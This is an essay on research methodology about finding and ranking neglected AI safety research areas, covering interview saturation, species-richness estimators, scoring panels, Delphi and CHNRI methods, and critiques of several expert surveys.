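| Share who would raise the view | 5 interviews | 12 interviews | 17 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 93% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 58% | 79% |
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 29% | 45% |

A researcher who does twelve interviews is likely to hear a view that a fifth of the field would raise, but unlikely to hear one that only a fiftieth would raise. To have a 95% chance of hearing the rarer view, the researcher would need 149 interviews.

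The formula also shows that a view nobody mentions may still be fairly common. If nobody in 17 interviews raises a view, as many as 16% of the field might still raise it if interviewed, because the chance of hearing it from none of the 17 would be 0.84¹⁷, or about 5%. If only half of those who hold the view would think to bring it up, as many as about 32% could hold it.

These figures assume that the interviewees are a random sample and that their answers are independent of one another. Referrals break both assumptions. In the extreme case, 17 interviewees come from four offices and everyone in an office would raise the same topics. The 17 interviews are then equivalent to only four independent ones, and the chance of hearing a view that 10% of offices would raise falls from 83% to 34%.

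If no insider would mention a gap (p = 0), interviewing more insiders will not reveal it. The researcher has to interview other people or find the gap some other way.

Hennink and Kaiser object to using formulas like this to set a sample size, because researchers rarely draw random samples and don't know p in advance. They think the results look more scientifically precise than they are, which is a good reason not to claim that a study needs exactly 29 interviews. But researchers can read the table without knowing p, and it gives a best case for what a random sample of that size would catch.

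### What the simulations assumed

Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, simulated 1,100 populations of 5,000 sources, with up to 101 codes each, to estimate how many sources a researcher needs to hear every code at least once. The average chance that a source would reveal a given code ranged from 9% to 91%.

How common the codes were mattered much more than how many there were. In a simple case of the detection formula, a population has 10 themes and each person has a 10% chance of raising each one. A researcher then needs 51 interviews for a 95% chance of hearing them all. With 100 themes, the researcher needs only 72 interviews, but with 10 themes and a 5% chance of each being raised, the number is 103.

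When codes were rare, the number of sources needed depended heavily on how the researcher chose them. With 101 codes that had an average chance below 10% of appearing in a given source, random sampling generally needed more than 1,000 sources. About 46 were enough if every source added at least one new code, and about 20 were enough if the researcher always picked the source with the most new codes.

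Van Rijnsoever's recommendation to aim for at least one new code per source is weak support for studies with fewer than 50 interviews, because the simulation didn't count sources that added nothing. Researchers often find out that an interview adds nothing only after doing it. Asking people beforehand what they know about can help, but researchers can't easily screen for an idea they have never heard of.

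### Estimating the themes nobody raised

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species, since a survey usually misses some rare ones. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the rarest species in the sample to estimate how many are missing. Applied to interviews, with f₁ themes that exactly one person raised and f₂ themes that exactly two people raised, it is:

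unheard themes ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If 12 themes came up once and six came up twice, the estimate is 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12, so at least 12 more themes probably exist that have not come up. Interviews that produce many single mentions nearly missed those themes, and have probably missed others like them. If every theme has come up at least twice, the estimate is zero.

*Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators* (Chao, Colwell and colleagues, 2009) also gives a version for data that record only whether each sample contained a species. This version fits interviews better, since a researcher usually counts a theme once per person. It multiplies the estimate by (t − 1) ÷ t, where t is the number of interviews, so with 17 interviews the estimate falls from 12 to 11.3. The paper's method for estimating further sampling suggests that hearing all the missing themes would take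 at least 84 more interviews.

Weller and colleagues applied Chao's lower bound to some of their lists. In one, 33 people named 62 fruits, and the estimated total was 73. In another, 63 people named 143 fabrics, and the estimated total was 753. A simpler model, based on how quickly new answers became rare, gave an estimate of 210 fabrics. Because the two fabric estimates differ so much, it is safer to treat such an estimate as a sign that many answers are missing than as a way to count them.

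The estimate assumes random, independent sampling, and shared sources can make it far too low. If three of the 12 themes raised once get a second mention because another interviewee has read the same essay, there are now nine themes raised once and nine raised twice. The estimate drops from 12 to 4.5, although the researcher has heard no new themes. Deliberately choosing very different people can have the opposite effect by producing more single mentions. Like the detection formula, the estimate also leaves out any theme that nobody in the sampled population would raise.

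### Why a count of mentions is not a vote

People answer an open question with what comes to mind, which only partly reflects what they believe. In one dataset that Weller and colleagues analysed, 31 people listed the characteristics of a good team leader. Only 45% mentioned listening and 29% honesty. Presumably more than 29% would have agreed that a good leader is honest, but many didn't think of it or thought it too obvious to write down.

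Counts of mentions can also rank two research topics in the wrong order if people are more likely to bring up one than the other. Suppose that 30% of researchers think topic A is neglected, and 80% of those would mention it unprompted. Another 60% think topic B is neglected, but only 20% of those would mention it. Then 24% of interviewees would mention topic A and 12% would mention topic B, although twice as many researchers think B is neglected.

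The counts in *Big Picture AI Safety* are minimums, as McLean warned. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted the takeover story and two rejected it. The other eight could hold either view, so the share who accepted it could be anywhere from 41% (7 of 17) to 88% (15 of 17).

Even if everyone had given a clear answer, 17 people would be too few to estimate a percentage precisely. Six of them chose mechanistic interpretability. If the 17 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the field that would choose it would be 14% to 62%.

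A popular essay can also raise a topic's count without changing anyone's mind, by reminding people that the topic exists. Suppose 10% of researchers would mention a topic on their own, but 60% would after reading an essay about it. If half of the 17 interviewees have read the essay, about six would mention the topic on average, compared with about two if nobody had read it. The essay may be right about the gap, but the four extra mentions aren't independent discoveries of it.

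McLean asked interviewees to answer from their own model of the world and not defer to others, but an essay could still bring a topic to mind.

### Asking "what is missing?" and showing a list

An open question can bring up a topic the researcher has never heard of, which a fixed list cannot do. But most people stop answering long before they run out of ideas. Weller and colleagues looked at the items named by at least a fifth of the first 20 people in each set. With full lists, the first ten people nearly always named more than 95% of these items. With three answers per person, they named only 53%.

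The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because an item that exactly four of 20 people named would turn up among a random ten of them 96% of the time. The drop to 53% is more useful because it shows how much an interviewer loses by accepting a few answers and moving on. Asking "What else?" helps, and repeating people's earlier answers back to them before asking for more increased the number of items by about half.

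Showing interviewees a list of topics makes their silence on a topic easier to interpret, because the researcher can ask about each one directly. But people may agree that a topic is neglected because it sounds important, and they are unlikely to bring up topics the list leaves out. The answers will also look saturated sooner. In the studies that Squire and colleagues examined, more structured interviews needed fewer participants to reach 90% of their codes.

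It is therefore best to ask an open question first, then probe, and then show a list. The list should combine topics from published agendas, earlier interviews and outsiders. Since the first interviewees can't see topics that come up later, the researcher can send everyone the same final list after the last interview. For each topic, people should be able to answer "neglected", "not neglected" or "don't know". To check for careless agreement, the researcher can include one or two topics known to be well staffed. If people call those neglected too, their other answers deserve less weight.

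The researcher should report the topics people volunteer separately from their answers about a list of topics. For example, four of 20 people might volunteer a topic, while 11 call it neglected when they see it on the list, three disagree and six don't know. The four mentions show that the topic is on some people's minds, but the 11 answers are a better measure of support. How many people must score the topics before their order is stable is a separate question.

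### How coding changes the counts

Before counting mentions, the researcher has to decide which answers are the same. Suppose that in 20 interviews, four people want ways to tell from a model's internal activity that it is lying, three others want tests that a model can't recognise as tests, and another three want better monitoring of models' written reasoning. Five people want research on protecting models from theft. If the researcher counts each request separately, protection from theft comes first with five mentions, but grouping the first three requests under "detecting deception" puts that category first with ten.

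Neither version is wrong, but they would lead a funder to different decisions. Guest, Bunce and Johnson call this the "lumper-splitter problem" and mention researchers who use more than 500 codes and others who extract only four or five themes. Broad codes also make saturation come sooner. If every answer is coded as "more alignment research", interviews after the first add no new codes.

The Chao1 estimate is just as sensitive to how themes are grouped. If a researcher merged the 12 themes raised once into six themes, each raised by two people, no single mentions would remain. The estimate of unheard themes would fall from 12 to zero without any new interviews.

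Having two people code some of the same transcripts shows how much the counts depend on one person's judgement. Guest, Bunce and Johnson measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They discussed and redefined every code that scored 0.5 or less, and their overall score was 0.82. But two coders can agree perfectly on codes that are too broad to be useful.

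A study of gaps should use codes narrow enough that a funder could pay for work on each one, then group them into broader topics. The researcher should publish the counts at both levels and a short definition of each code. If a topic ranks first only after grouping, readers can then see which requests put it there.

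## Turning opinions into a ranking: scoring panels and the Delphi method

Interviews can turn up dozens of possible gaps, and a funder who can afford to fill only five needs a way to choose. Since counts of mentions are a poor guide, researchers often ask a panel to score every gap. The resulting ranking can look much more precise than the opinions behind it.

### Ranking AI security projects

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the RAND and Irregular study that got five interviews from 30 invitations, is a good example because it describes its method in detail. Its aim was to identify the projects that would do most for AI security, a field that overlaps with AI safety and includes protecting models from theft and containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on.

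The five interviews lasted about an hour each, and the researchers used their notes to list 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, which left 68. Participants individually rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups.

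Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers also searched for existing work on each project, leaving out student projects and anything else too small to make much progress. Gekker and colleagues combined the results in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three efforts already exist, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value, assuming all four contribute equally.

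Before averaging the importance ratings, the team recoded them. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. These values were meant to match how the participants' guide described each rating. A steep scale is defensible, since the best project may be worth many times as much as a merely good one, but it makes a project's average depend almost entirely on how many people gave it a 5.

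### How much one rating can change

If all 14 participants rate a project and one of them switches from a 4 to a 5, the project's average rises by 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14). The three projects rated most important were within 0.9 points of each other.

The real ranking was even more sensitive, because participants could skip projects. Each recoded rating can take only five values, so the published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out how many people rated a project and what they gave it. These are the top five:

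| Project | Raters | Ratings of 5 | Recoded average | Average on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 9 | 4 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| Government sharing of intelligence on threats with AI companies | 12 | 5 | 46.75 | 4.33 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 12 | 5 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 11 | 4 | 42.73 | 4.36 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 11 | 4 | 41.00 | 4.09 |

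Only nine people rated the deterrence strategy. If one of the four who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, its average would have fallen by 10 points and it would have dropped from first to seventh. On the original scale, before recoding, it would have been joint seventh in the published top ten. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect models and data while they are in use, would have been first.

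Even if the nine raters were a random sample of experts, the standard error of the deterrence strategy's average would be about 17 points. The gap between first and tenth place was less than 12 points. A funder could reasonably conclude that all ten projects had strong support, but not that the first deserves money before the tenth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledged that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgements and that the recoding may amplify extreme ratings.

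### The cheapest projects rise to the top

The cost-effectiveness ranking is even more fragile. A public collection of AI security guides and training materials came first, with a score of 2.29. Twelve people rated its importance, with an average of 2.75 out of 5, and only one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its recoded importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to 0.33, dropping it out of the top ten.

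Existing work that the researchers missed could have a similar effect. If they found no existing efforts, discovering one would halve a project's score, because the last part of the formula would go from 1 to 2. If they had already found nine efforts, discovering a tenth would lower the score by only 9%. The formula is therefore most sensitive to a missed project when the researchers have found no existing work. Gekker and colleagues warned that they had probably undercounted confidential work in companies and governments, although they made informal enquiries to reduce the problem.

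The formula also strongly favours cheap projects. Confidential computing scored almost five times as high as the collection of guides for importance, but the guides scored roughly 100 times as high for cost-effectiveness. Several other projects in the cost-effectiveness top ten would mainly produce documents, such as standards, a shared vocabulary and incident response plans. This ranking may be useful to someone with a small budget, but a funder with $50 million would quickly run out of cheap projects and should probably pay more attention to the importance ratings.

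### Conflicts of interest

Three of the study's authors work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. The company sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for red-teaming scored second and third highest for cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the study recommends several kinds of control over agents.

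The paper discloses all this at the front and says its recommendations could expand the market for both companies' products. RAND also sent it to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome. After showing them the full disclosure, RAND asked whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors' companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

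That is a sensible precaution, but it can't show what list an independent team would have drawn up. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, so they could have unintentionally influenced which projects people considered. In a study like this, publishing each rater's scores without names would let readers see whether a conclusion depends on one or two people. Someone with no stake in the result should also write the project descriptions.

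### The CHNRI method

Health researchers have a more established way to rank ideas. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed it from 2005 with World Bank funding, and researchers have since used it in more than 50 published exercises. Rudan (2016) explains the method in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*.

The organisers first define the context, including whose health they want to improve, how soon they need results and how much risk the funder will accept. They then choose criteria. The five standard ones are whether research could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether anyone could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would help the people who are worst off.

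Experts propose research ideas, and the organisers merge similar ones, often ending up with 100 to 200. Experts then judge every idea against every criterion. "Yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and experts leave an answer blank if they don't know enough to judge. Suppose 20 experts judge whether a study could answer its question, and 12 say yes, four say no, two are undecided and two leave it blank. Excluding the blanks, the score is (12 + 1) ÷ 18, or 72%. An idea's overall score is the average across the criteria.

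With 14 scorers and five criteria, one person switching from "no" to "yes" on one criterion raises the overall score by 1.4 points out of 100, so any one answer has limited influence. The questions are also more specific than "How important is this?", so a funder can see why an idea scored badly.

But averaging the criteria can hide a fatal flaw. A study that everyone thinks couldn't answer its question still scores 80% if they all say yes to the other four criteria. The method's designers therefore let funders and other interested groups set a minimum score that an idea must reach on a criterion to qualify as a priority.

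The standard criteria also don't cover how much work already exists, so a high score doesn't mean that an idea is neglected. One exercise on primary health care added a criterion for whether the research would fill a critical gap in knowledge. An AI safety version would need a similar criterion, and might replace the question about delivering a treatment with one about whether AI companies would use the results.

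### How many scorers a stable ranking needs

According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025), 45 to 55 scorers are enough for "very stable rankings". Rudan led the development of the method, and the figure comes from one exercise on newborn health, in which 91 people scored 205 ideas.

In another article called *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) used the 91 people's answers to simulate smaller panels. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and compared each sample's 20 highest-ranked ideas with the full group's. With 15 scorers, the two lists typically had 12 ideas in common. With 55, they had 15 in common, and adding more scorers made little difference. With 45 scorers, the ranking of all 205 ideas reached a correlation of 0.95 with the full group's.

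The researchers themselves chose the cut-offs of 15 shared ideas and a 0.95 correlation. A panel that just met the first cut-off would still have five different ideas in its top 20. If the funder could pay for only 20 ideas, a quarter of the money would go to different research.

Sachiyo Yoshida then repeated the test on three more exercises for a doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities* (2019). The results differed so much that the thesis does not recommend a sample size.

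| Exercise | Scorers | Ideas | Scorers needed to share 15 of the top 20 | Scorers needed for a 0.95 correlation | Shared top-20 ideas expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn health | 91 | 205 | 55 | 45 | 2 |
| Maternal and perinatal health | 130 | 190 | about 125 | 110 | 2 |
| Disability | 50 | 83 | 20 | about 50 | 5 |
| Quality of maternity care | 270 | 30 | 5 | 150 | 13 |

The last column, which is not in the thesis, explains why five scorers were enough in the maternity care exercise. The list had only 30 ideas, so two top-20 lists drawn at random would share about 13 of them (20 × 20 ÷ 30), and the five scorers did little better than chance. Getting the whole list in a stable order took 150 people, probably because the ideas had very similar scores.

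The maternal and perinatal exercise needed more people than the other exercises to agree on a top 20. Yoshida thought this might be because it covered a broad range of subjects, from abortion to health systems. A ranking of AI safety research would also be broad, since it might compare interpretability with export controls.

The number of scorers needed depends mostly on how close the ideas are in support. Suppose 60% of a field would say yes to one topic and 50% to another. If people's answers about the two topics are unrelated, a random panel of 15 has about a 29% chance of putting them in the wrong order. With 55 people, the chance is still about 14%. A researcher should therefore not choose a sample size first and then trust the resulting order.

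None of these simulations accounts for people who refuse to take part. In the newborn exercise, 501 of the people invited didn't score the ideas. Some of those who did may have had a personal interest in them, which Yoshida saw as a substantial potential source of bias. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would make the ranking more stable but not more representative.

### Whether separate panels agree

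Simulated panels all draw on the same people, so they can't show what would happen if a second team recruited its own experts. Yoshida and colleagues came closer by dividing the 91 scorers into groups and comparing each group's top 20 ideas. The lists from the 61 researchers and the 30 people in other jobs had 10 ideas in common, while those from the 53 people in rich countries and the 38 in poorer ones had only eight.

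Smaller groups give less stable rankings, so chance explains some of this disagreement. Yoshida and colleagues thought the difference between countries was more likely to be real than the difference between researchers and others. People in poorer countries were also more optimistic, with a median score of 72 compared with 57.

A more direct test comes from medicine. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (1998), Paul Shekelle and colleagues formed three panels of nine experts to judge when patients should have procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Three more panels judged hysterectomies. The panels for each procedure worked separately but rated the same cases. They agreed moderately on which procedures were inappropriate, with a kappa of about 0.5 for both the heart procedures and hysterectomies. They agreed much better on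 which heart procedures were necessary (0.83).

Moderate agreement could still lead to very different decisions. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to real patients, they could find twice as many inappropriate procedures using one panel's criteria as using another's. These experts could draw on clinical trials and their own experience with patients. A panel judging research that nobody has done has less evidence to draw on, so two AI safety panels would probably agree less well, unless their members came from the same circle.

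### How a Delphi panel works

CHNRI scorers normally answer once and don't see one another's answers. Delphi panelists answer again after learning what the others said. Researchers at RAND developed Delphi after the Second World War, hoping to pool experts' knowledge without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate.

A typical Delphi has these steps:

1. The organisers choose the panel and write the questions.
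2. Each member answers privately, ideally with reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary, such as the median and the range of the middle half of answers, along with some of the reasons.
4. Members answer again, and can keep or change their first answers.
5. The organisers repeat this once or twice, or until the answers stop changing much, and report the final median and spread.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early example in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest estimate was about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate.

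A panel can also agree on something false. In another early Delphi, seven people predicted the winner of the 1952 US presidential election. After four rounds, they converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

### Does Delphi make answers more accurate?

The 1952 example comes from *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended that governments and companies stop using it until experiments had validated it.

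Sackman complained that experts give snap judgements. As a panellist in a study of home communications, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or one every 19 seconds, and told the organisers that the answers deserved no confidence. Sackman also complained that short questions about complicated events mean different things to different people. Agreement on when "mass information utilities" will be common is worth little if one person is thinking of printed books and another of computer networks. Both problems could easily affect a panel scoring 68 research projects from one-line descriptions.

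Sackman's evidence against Delphi's accuracy was thin, however, and the critique described its broader conclusion about published results as "suggested, but not proven". Later reviews compared Delphi with other methods. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted which method performed better in each study:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
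|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate answers without feedback | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen about 1% of the time. A split at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would happen about 22% of the time, so the evidence that Delphi beats discussion is much weaker. The tallies also don't show how large the differences were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, such as meetings in which people write down their answers before talking.

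Fred Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) was more negative, finding no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. Laboratory studies may not settle the question, because they often differ from the original idea of Delphi. *Delphi* (1991), an earlier review, noted that these studies failed to control factors such as how much the panellists knew. A student changing an answer to a general knowledge question may also behave quite differently from a researcher defending ten years of work.

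A second round probably helps when questions have factual answers and some panellists know more than others. This gives less support for using Delphi to decide which research a field should do.

### The pull of the majority

Woudenberg thought that Delphi panels reach consensus mainly because people conform to the group answer, with new information playing little part. Conformity and new information are hard to tell apart because either can narrow the range of estimates. Suppose panellists' estimates of how many people work on a topic range from 5 to 85, with a median of 25. If they all move halfway towards the median after each of two summaries of the group's answers, the range shrinks to between 20 and 40. The panel looks far more certain, but the median is still 25 and nobody has learned anything about the topic.

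Delphi improves the median only if people who are wrong change their estimates more than people who are right. That could happen if someone who has just counted the teams stays at 60 and explains why, and the others move toward 60. If that person instead assumes the others know better and drops to 30, the second round makes the answer worse.

Sackman describes a 1930s experiment that shows how easily a number can sway people who are unsure. The psychologist Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party, which was about 35,000 at the time. Their guesses varied enormously, and 30% said at least a million. McGregor then gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, and 76% predicted between 150,000 and 200,000. Sackman compared this to the second round of a Delphi, though the comparison isn't perfect because these people thought they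 were seeing facts, not other people's guesses.

More recent work suggests that exchanging reasons doesn't remove the problem. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) compared two kinds of Delphi panel, one where members exchanged reasons and one where they saw only each other's answers. In both, the majority opinion was the strongest influence on whether people changed their minds.

Anonymity still helps against deference to a particular person, because nobody knows which answer came from the head of a famous laboratory. It doesn't help if most of the panel held that person's opinion before the first round. The summary will then show that opinion as the majority view, and people who disagree may change their answers to match.

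### Facts and judgements of value

Defenders of expert panels often point out that groups are accurate on questions with known answers. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues tested this on about 170 second-year medical students. The group's median answer was more accurate than about 79% of the students on medical questions, 88% on general knowledge and 93% on astronomy.

The group's mean ranked in the bottom quarter on medicine and near the very bottom on the other two subjects, because a few wild guesses distorted it. The students' median estimate of the number of human genes was 38,000, but their mean was over a billion. A researcher who asks informants how many people work on a topic should therefore use the median.

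The gene question also shows how a whole group can be wrong together. The correct answer at the time was 23,000, but scientists had only recently lowered it from about 40,000, and the students had probably learned the older figure. The median corrects for scattered individual mistakes, but not for one that everyone learned from the same source.

Rudan and colleagues argued that knowledge is an important part of opinion, so groups should also be better than individuals at judging research ideas. This is plausible for factual questions, such as whether a method already exists, but less convincing for the value of a result, because people can agree on the facts and still care about different things.

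Rudan and colleagues acknowledged that a ranking of research ideas can't be checked objectively. Ideas at the bottom are unlikely to get funding, so nobody finds out what they would have achieved. Even if a highly ranked idea succeeds, that doesn't show it was a better choice than the ones the funder rejected.

### A Delphi on the risks of AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that compared 24 risks from AI, from fraud to AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. The study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts in 37 countries, 79% of whom completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and one another's anonymized reasons.

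The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm over five years. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the five risks with the highest expected severity were:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Estimated chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
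| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Catastrophic harm here means, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With averages this close, even a panel this size couldn't rank the five reliably. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

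The ranking also depended on the question asked. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, people relying too heavily on AI or using it unsafely came eighth out of 24, but it came 20th when the risks were ranked by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggested that the experts may weigh things the severity scale missed, or that some risks outside their own field may come to mind more easily.

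Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. They counted the panel as agreeing if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. By this rule, the panel agreed on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule itself explains part of the difference. On a five-point scale, the median can be 5 only if about half the panel chose 5, which is already close to the 60% threshold, but it can be 3 when far fewer people chose 3.

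Recruitment is a larger concern. The team invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues warned that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own area. Later rounds can't correct for this because only panel members reply to the summary.

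The study's main limitation for someone planning research is that it ranked risks, not research gaps. It didn't assess which measures would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce. A severe risk may already have plenty of good researchers, while a smaller one may have an easy solution that nobody is working on. A funder could use the results to decide which problems to look into, but would then need to find out who is working on them and what more research could achieve.

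### Running a panel on research gaps

As in an interview, the researcher should ask for facts before judgements. The researcher can ask panellists how many people work on each topic, check the median answer against public records, and correct it if someone names a missing team. All panellists should then see the same count before deciding whether that is enough people.

The list should be short enough for panellists to think about each item. With 25 topics and five yes-or-no criteria, each panellist must give 125 answers. At Sackman's pace of 19 seconds each, that takes 40 minutes, and careful answers would take longer. If the interviews produced 70 topics, the researcher could divide them among panellists at random, though each topic would still need enough scorers. If panellists chose which topics to score, each topic would be scored by its own specialists.

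After the first round, it is better to send panellists the reasons before the numbers, so that they can consider each argument without knowing how popular it is. The summary should include the minority's reasons, particularly any that mention a fact others could check, such as a failed experiment. The researcher should ask anyone who changes an answer what persuaded them. If 12 people move towards the median and only two can name a reason, the new agreement deserves little weight.

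The researcher should report the first-round scores next to the final ones. The researcher should also use the first-round scores to test how stable the ranking is, because people's later answers are no longer independent. To do this, the researcher can draw a new panel of the same size at random from the first-round scorers, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ranking. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each topic makes the top five. A topic that does so 950 times is a much safer choice than one that does so 550 times, even if they are next to each other in the published ranking. Topics that keep swapping places should share a rank. If scores need recoding, the researcher should choose the values before seeing any answers and report whether a plain average puts the same topics at the top.

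With 40 panellists, the researcher could also randomly split them into two Delphi panels of 20 and keep the feedback separate. If the panels settle on different priorities, the final ranking probably depends heavily on chance or on which opinion happened to be in the majority at the start. If they agree, the result is more reliable, but both panels still come from the same 40 people. A panel recruited by a different team from different contacts would be a harder test.

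## Checking interviews against a survey of researchers

Twenty interviews can't show how many other researchers agree that a topic is neglected. A survey can give a better idea, and it adds anonymity and a response rate. But it leaves no room for follow-up questions and misses most topics that aren't on its list.

A survey also needs a sampling frame, which researchers often have to build themselves. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers online since 2020 and invited a random 99,516 of them. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were 4.3% of those invited, so comparing response rates across surveys requires checking what each one counts.

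### How the IAPS survey worked

The survey most like an interview study of research gaps comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 technical research areas in 20 categories. They started mainly from a 2024 review of open problems in making large language models safe, revised the list with about 15 experts, and tested the survey on a small group. They deliberately left out governance and social research, so respondents could not rate those above technical work.

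They then invited 515 people, mainly authors of papers they had chosen as examples of work in each area. Fifty-three took part, which is 10.3%, though the paper gives 10.6%. Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them, skipping any they didn't know well. For each area, they said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

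- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

The respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten each. The average was only 5.2 per area, and many areas got fewer. O'Brien and colleagues invited 45 extra experts in categories that were short of answers, but still dropped the 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. These included every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of AI systems other than language models.

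The number of ratings mostly shows who answered the survey and which categories they chose, so a low count doesn't mean that these areas scored badly or that nobody works on them. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which counted publications, found that fairness makes up about 40% of AI ethics papers and privacy about 22%. In contrast, 11 people rated embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, even though the theoretical tradition it belongs to, agent foundations, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

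### First place with three ratings

These are the six highest-ranked areas, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
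| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its score to 19.13, level with fifth place. If one of the three had skipped the question, the area would have dropped out of the ranking. A single rating affects the sixth area much less, because it has 16 importance ratings and an extra 3 would lower its score by only about 0.3.

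Averages of a few ratings vary more than averages of many, so areas with few ratings tend to rank near the top or bottom. The top three areas and the bottom four all had only three or four ratings per question, while the five areas with 14 or more all ranked between sixth and 25th.

The ranking also makes the results for different areas seem to support each other more than they do. All six areas about interactions between multiple AI systems finished in the top 18, which O'Brien and colleagues took as a sign of growing concern. But at most seven people rated each area, and they were probably the same people each time, because respondents chose whole categories to rate. The six rankings are therefore closer to one result than to six.

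The published top 15 also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but the 11th and 12th areas average 3.86 and 3.5 on tractability. The areas ranked 16th and 19th meet the rule but were left out. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly ask readers to treat the results as directional. The ratings support the claim that these specialists value testing and monitoring, but not the order of the areas.

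### Rating one's own field

Most of the people invited had published on the areas in the survey, and the instructions told them to stick to what they knew. The first page said the results would guide funders, so a respondent could help their own field by giving it a 5. Even an honest respondent may have joined their field because they thought it was unusually important.

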